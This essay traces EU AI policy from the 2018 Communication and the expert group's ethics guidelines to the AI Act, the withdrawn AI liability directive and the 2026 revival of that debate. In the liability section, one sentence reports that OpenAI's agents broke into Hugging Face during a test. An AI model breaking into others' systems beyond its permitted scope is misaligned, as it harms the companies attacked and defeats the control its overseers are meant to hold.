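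The proposed AI liability directive made little progress. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* records that the Council held only preliminary discussions and that Parliament's committee on the internal market called the proposal premature and unnecessary. In July 2024 the Commission sent both institutions a version adapted to the finished AI Act, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". The withdrawal became official that October.

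The announcement followed the Paris summit at which US Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation of AI. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) accepts that American opposition may have influenced the decision, but notes that the proposal already had poor prospects. National governments' reluctance seems the better explanation, although American pressure may have affected the timing.

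Supporters of the withdrawal argue that ordinary civil law and the new Product Liability Directive should be enough, a view taken in Reed Smith's *The EU legislative machine pulls back from ePrivacy Reg*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, argued that the AI Liability Directive would have led to different rules in different countries, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). Her argument is weak. Directives do leave room for national differences, but without one the member states keep their existing fault rules, which already differ.

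Axel Voss, the German conservative who led Parliament's work on the proposal, accused the Commission of choosing a "Wild West approach that only benefits Big Tech", as quoted by the law firm Wiggin. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped to negotiate the AI Act, objects that fines under the Act can punish a company without compensating its victims.

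Benifei's objection is strongest for harm outside the new Product Liability Directive, which compensates only natural persons and covers injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of private data. A rejected job applicant would usually get nothing under it, and neither would a company whose systems an AI agent had attacked. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The withdrawn directive might have helped a company in that position prove its case, but the company would still have had to show fault under national law.

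The incident helped revive the debate. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported that Socialists and Greens in Parliament called for new liability rules on 22 October 2026. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wanted the rules to cover the testing and development of AI too. The Swedish conservative Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook. Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, defended the withdrawal and blamed "a big reluctance by the Council". But conservatives are not united on the matter. In the same debate, Voss proposed an international inspection regime for AI that would include liability requirements.

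## From the expert group to the AI Act: how far the Communication set the course

The Communication handled ethics separately from liability. It assigned the development of ethics guidelines to the European AI Alliance, a forum open to companies, researchers, trade unions and anyone else with an interest. It mentioned the High-Level Expert Group on AI only in a footnote linking to the call for members. In practice, the expert group wrote the guidelines and the Alliance commented on them.

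The Commission had planned this arrangement before the Communication appeared. Its *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members*, published in March 2018, assigned the experts to propose the guidelines and steer the Alliance, whose other members would discuss the drafts online and in workshops. DG CNECT kept a good deal of control. Its director-general appointed the experts, Directorate A's robotics and AI unit handled the applications, and nothing the group wrote would oblige the Commission to act.

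The call provided for up to 30 members. After about 500 applications, DG CNECT appointed 52 people, 30 men and 22 women, according to AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that had a seat in the group. The European Commission's *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018) is dated 14 June, so the Alliance opened before the Communication's July deadline. Ulnicane's history of EU AI policy, *Artificial intelligence in the European Union* (2022), puts the Alliance's membership in 2019 at more than 2,700.

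Of the 52 experts, 23 came from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines* includes lobbying associations and so counts 26 industry representatives. It counts only four specialists in ethics. The chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, sat on the supervisory board of the software company SAP, which also had an employee in the group. Breton's 2022 reply to a parliamentary question, *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*, argues that the group needed companies of different sizes and sectors because its work went well beyond ethics. This does not explain why the Commission chose so few ethicists. By his count, the group ended with 50 members: 23 from industry, 17 from academia, six from civil society and four from public bodies.

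### What the experts wrote

The group had to write ethics guidelines for people who build or use AI, and policy and investment recommendations for governments and the EU institutions. It published a draft of the guidelines on 18 December 2018, in time for the Communication's end-of-year deadline. More than 500 people and organisations commented, and the final version appeared on 8 April 2019. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) describes the drafting in detail. Smuha had coordinated the group at DG CNECT, so she knew the process well but was not a neutral observer.

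The experts defined "trustworthy AI" as lawful, ethical and robust. They started from four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. From these they derived seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental wellbeing
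- accountability

A list of questions then turns each requirement into checks for developers, such as whether a planned system would affect fundamental rights like freedom of expression.

The guidelines are voluntary. On the day they came out, the Commission endorsed the seven requirements and gave itself a year to see whether companies followed them or it had to regulate, according to Agence Europe's *Ethical dimension of artificial intelligence*.

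The experts went further in their 33 recommendations of 26 June 2019. They asked the EU to explore binding rules for the uses of AI that worried them most. For systems that could significantly affect people's lives, they wanted it to consider mandatory traceability, auditability and oversight before use.

### "Ethics washing"

The sharpest criticism of the guidelines came from a member of the group, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who called them "ethics washing". In slides for an event at the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) defined the term as cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation.

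Metzinger's main evidence was the removal of "red lines". He and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the fashion retailer Zalando, had to list things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, scoring citizens, identifying people automatically by their faces, and covert AI systems. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that industry members then pushed to delete the term "red lines" from the whole document. The final version has a section on "critical concerns" instead.

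Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC, also a member, gave a similar account and named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DIGITALEUROPE, as a leading opponent of the red lines. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. In DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), she called the result a breakthrough and credited the group's diversity.

Smuha replies that the group adopted the guidelines by consensus, so no interest could impose its views on the others. Every member signed, including Metzinger, and nobody used the right to add a dissenting opinion. But a consensus rule lets a determined minority block a proposal. If consensus had failed, the group could have voted, but a proposal needed a majority of the members. Industry held half the seats, so supporters of red lines would have needed at least one industry vote even if everyone else had backed them.

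Smuha is more convincing when she argues that critics should not blame the experts for writing non-binding guidelines, since that is what the Commission had asked for. The guidelines also kept some firm language. They say that if developers can find no ethically acceptable trade-off, they should not go ahead with the system in that form.

Industry pressure does not explain every deletion either. A section on long-term risks, such as systems becoming intelligent enough to act independently of people, shrank to a footnote. According to Klöver and Fanta, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi had threatened to withdraw if it stayed. Smuha recalls that the experts argued about this until the last hour of their last meeting, and that disagreements often cut across industry, academia and civil society. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had worked with Metzinger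 on passages that the group did not use. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, shared Metzinger's disappointment.

The charge is well supported as an account of how the red lines disappeared, but the prediction that ethics would replace law has not held up. The group did interrupt its discussion of legislation in November 2018 to finish the guidelines, which suited companies that wanted no new rules. Yet it still delivered its recommendations in the summer of 2019, as the Commission had planned, and they included the phrase "red lines" again.

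Metzinger's own view was mixed. In his newspaper article, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* reprints in part, he called the guidelines the best in the world on the subject. He thought only the next Commission could realistically set convincing red lines. He later told Forschung & Lehre (2021), a German magazine on higher education, that the basic European idea was exactly right.

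### The turn to binding law

In July 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, then the candidate for Commission president, promised to propose legislation on the human and ethical implications of AI in her first 100 days. She took office on 1 December. On 19 February 2020, within the 100 days, the Commission published a White Paper, a consultation document that set out options for a law but contained no draft.

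The Commission suggested mandatory requirements for high-risk AI only. A system would normally count as high-risk if it was used in a sensitive sector, such as health care or transport, and in a way that could cause serious harm. Software for scheduling hospital appointments would usually be exempt, because its faults rarely injure anyone. Suppliers of other systems could apply for a voluntary quality label. The Commission also called for a public debate on face recognition in public places. Its proposals did not cover military AI.

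Metzinger and another philosopher in the group, Mark Coeckelbergh, complained in the Tagesspiegel Background article *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had not listened to its own experts. Their criticism was fair on autonomous weapons, which the White Paper does not cover. But the requirements it proposed included human oversight, robustness and information for users, all close to requirements in the guidelines.

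Parliament formally asked for legislation on the ethics of AI in October 2020, and the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Council settled its position in December 2022 and Parliament in June 2023, as *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) recounts. Parliament approved the negotiated text in March 2024, and the Act entered into force that August.

The EU then postponed the duties for high-risk systems through the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of those duties were due. Technical standards were late, and many countries had been slow to set up enforcement authorities, according to the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation*. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated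 products. The amendment also tightened the Act by banning AI "nudification" apps.

### Comparing the texts

If the Communication set the course for the AI Act, some of its ideas should reappear in the Act. The definition of AI can be compared because the Communication, the expert group and the Act each have one. IDEES quotes the expert group's version, and *From Frameworks to Factories* (Warso and Keseru, 2026) quotes Article 3 of the Act.

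| | Communication, 2018 | Expert group, 2019 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | Systems that display intelligent behaviour | Software, possibly with hardware, designed by humans | A machine-based system |
| Autonomy | "Some degree" | Not mentioned | "Varying levels" |
| Goals | Specific | Complex | Explicit or implicit |
| Activity | Analyses its environment and takes actions | Perceives its environment, interprets data and decides on the best action | Infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions |
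| Learning | Not mentioned | May learn a model and adapt its behaviour | May adapt after deployment |

The experts visibly expanded the 2018 definition, but Article 3 of the AI Act is closer to the OECD's definition, whose wording it largely follows. The EU took part in the OECD's work on AI principles, so the Communication may have had some indirect influence, though the legislators probably did not go back to it.

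The definitions also serve different purposes. In 2018 the Commission put its definition in an explanatory box, with spam filters among the everyday examples. The definition in the AI Act determines which systems the law covers, and the duties then depend on the risk a system poses. EUbusiness lists spam filters among the minimal-risk systems that the 2021 proposal did not regulate.

The right to know that one is dealing with a machine has changed less. The Communication says that people "should know" this. The experts listed covert AI among their critical concerns and recommended that AI systems identify themselves. Under Article 50 of the Act, providers must design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. Before the Communication, in March 2018, the Commission's advisory group on ethics in science had already called for limits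 on letting people mistake machines for humans.

The Commission wrote in 2018 that "consideration should be given" to telling users how to reach a human and to ensuring that someone could check or correct a system's decisions. Human oversight became the first of the experts' seven requirements and then a duty for high-risk systems under Article 14 of the AI Act. But Article 14 mainly concerns the staff who run a system, who must be able to understand, override and stop it.

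If a bank's AI system rejects a loan application, the AI Act gives the applicant a right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision. To have a person reconsider a fully automated decision, the applicant has to rely on the GDPR, which was already law when the Commission wrote the Communication. The promise to customers therefore depends at least as much on data protection law as on the AI Act.

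The AI Act kept the term "regulatory sandbox" but changed its meaning. In a 2018 footnote, the Commission described sandboxes as testing grounds for business models "that are not (yet) regulated", and it listed them among its investment plans. Under the AI Act, companies use sandboxes to develop or test systems with guidance from an authority, partly to learn how to comply with the Act. The detailed rules were still a draft at the end of 2025, and *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) cites that draft.

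### What has no source in 2018

The most distinctive parts of the AI Act are missing from the Communication. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) describes the Act's four levels of risk. Article 5 prohibits uses that pose an unacceptable risk. High-risk systems must meet detailed requirements, limited-risk systems are subject to transparency duties, and the rest are largely free of obligations.

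The bans resemble the red lines that the expert group deleted. Article 5 prohibits social scoring and restricts live face recognition by the police in public places. The Act imposes a transparency duty on disguised AI rather than banning it, and does not cover autonomous weapons because it excludes military AI. The resemblance does not prove that the Commission took the list from Metzinger and Bergmann. The digital rights organisation Access Now, for example, also urged the Commission to set red lines after the guidelines came out.

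The levels of risk have several likely sources. In October 2019, Germany's Data Ethics Commission proposed a five-level scheme that ranged from no special rules to a complete ban. The European Commission discussed this scheme in the White Paper. Klöver and Fanta had mentioned the German body as a possible case of politicians using ethics as a substitute for regulation.

Product safety law was another model for the Act. Berlucchi reports that Lucilla Sioli, the head of Directorate A, compared the Act to the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. This connects the Act to the Communication, in which the Commission praised the EU's safety rules and standards. But in 2018 the Commission was asking whether those rules still worked for AI, not proposing a new law modelled on them.

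Rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, came last. The Commission's 2021 proposal set no specific duties for them. The Council added some in its position of December 2022, and Parliament went further in 2023, after ChatGPT made such models famous. The 2018 Communication had described a narrower kind of AI, which learns from data and then automates decisions "in the same domain", such as a system that learns to spot cyber-attacks on one network.

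Makers of the most capable general-purpose models must now assess and reduce systemic risks. The EU's code of practice for these companies lists loss of control as one of these risks. The expert group had reduced a closely related subject to a footnote in 2019.

### The dispute over influence

Warso and Keseru, writing for the think tank Open Future, trace a regulatory course from the Communication through a series of frameworks to the AI Act. They write that the Commission's response to competition in 2018 "was a regulatory one" and that industrial policy took over around 2025. They rely on the Commission's statement that "a solid European framework is needed", but in the Communication that sentence introduces the entire strategy, including research funding and skills. Shortly before publication, the consultancy FleishmanHillard quoted the Commission as saying there was "no early commitment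 on regulation at this stage".

The view that the Communication was mainly an industrial strategy is easier to defend. Investment was its first pillar and the only one with a headline figure, and Directorate A had an economic mission. Metzinger expressed an extreme version of this view when he called the ethics debates "elegant public decorations for a large-scale investment strategy".

But regulation and industrial policy could be compatible. Ulnicane finds both market aims and EU values in the main documents from Parliament's 2017 resolution to the 2020 White Paper. Paul (2024), in *European artificial intelligence “trusted throughout the world”*, interprets the risk-based rules as a way of creating a competitive common market for AI. The Commission had made a similar argument in 2018, writing that an approach based on EU values would build trust and give Europe "a competitive edge". That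 argument is probably the strongest link between the Communication and the AI Act. It helps explain how officials with an industrial mission could later write a regulation without abandoning their original aims.

Other accounts place the decisive moment after the Communication. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles (2025), the urge to regulate began with von der Leyen's pledge in 2019, and the turn from ethics to law came with the 2021 proposal. *Taxonomy to Regulation* traces the agenda for the Act to the expert group and the White Paper. The Communication still matters in this account, but mainly because the expert group was part of the same initiative.

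Parliament also kept pressing for legislation. In 2019 a study for its science and technology panel called for legislation as soon as possible, according to *Algorithmic Governance for Explainability* (2023). But the Act's design did not come from Parliament's earlier requests. Parliament's 2017 resolution concentrated on civil law for robots and suggested that the most advanced ones might eventually become "electronic persons" in law. More than 200 researchers, business leaders and other experts objected to this idea in an open letter, and the AI Act does not include it.

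Von der Leyen's pledge probably mattered most for the decision to legislate, because it replaced the Communication's "if necessary" with a deadline. Smuha, writing that summer, presented the pledge as building on the previous Commission's work, which is partly right. The experts had already recommended binding rules, and the old Commission was due to review the voluntary approach by spring 2020. Without this preparation, a White Paper within 100 days would have been difficult. But under the old leadership, the review might well have led to changes in existing laws rather than a separate AI Act, since the Commission had spent 2018 arguing that the existing framework was strong.
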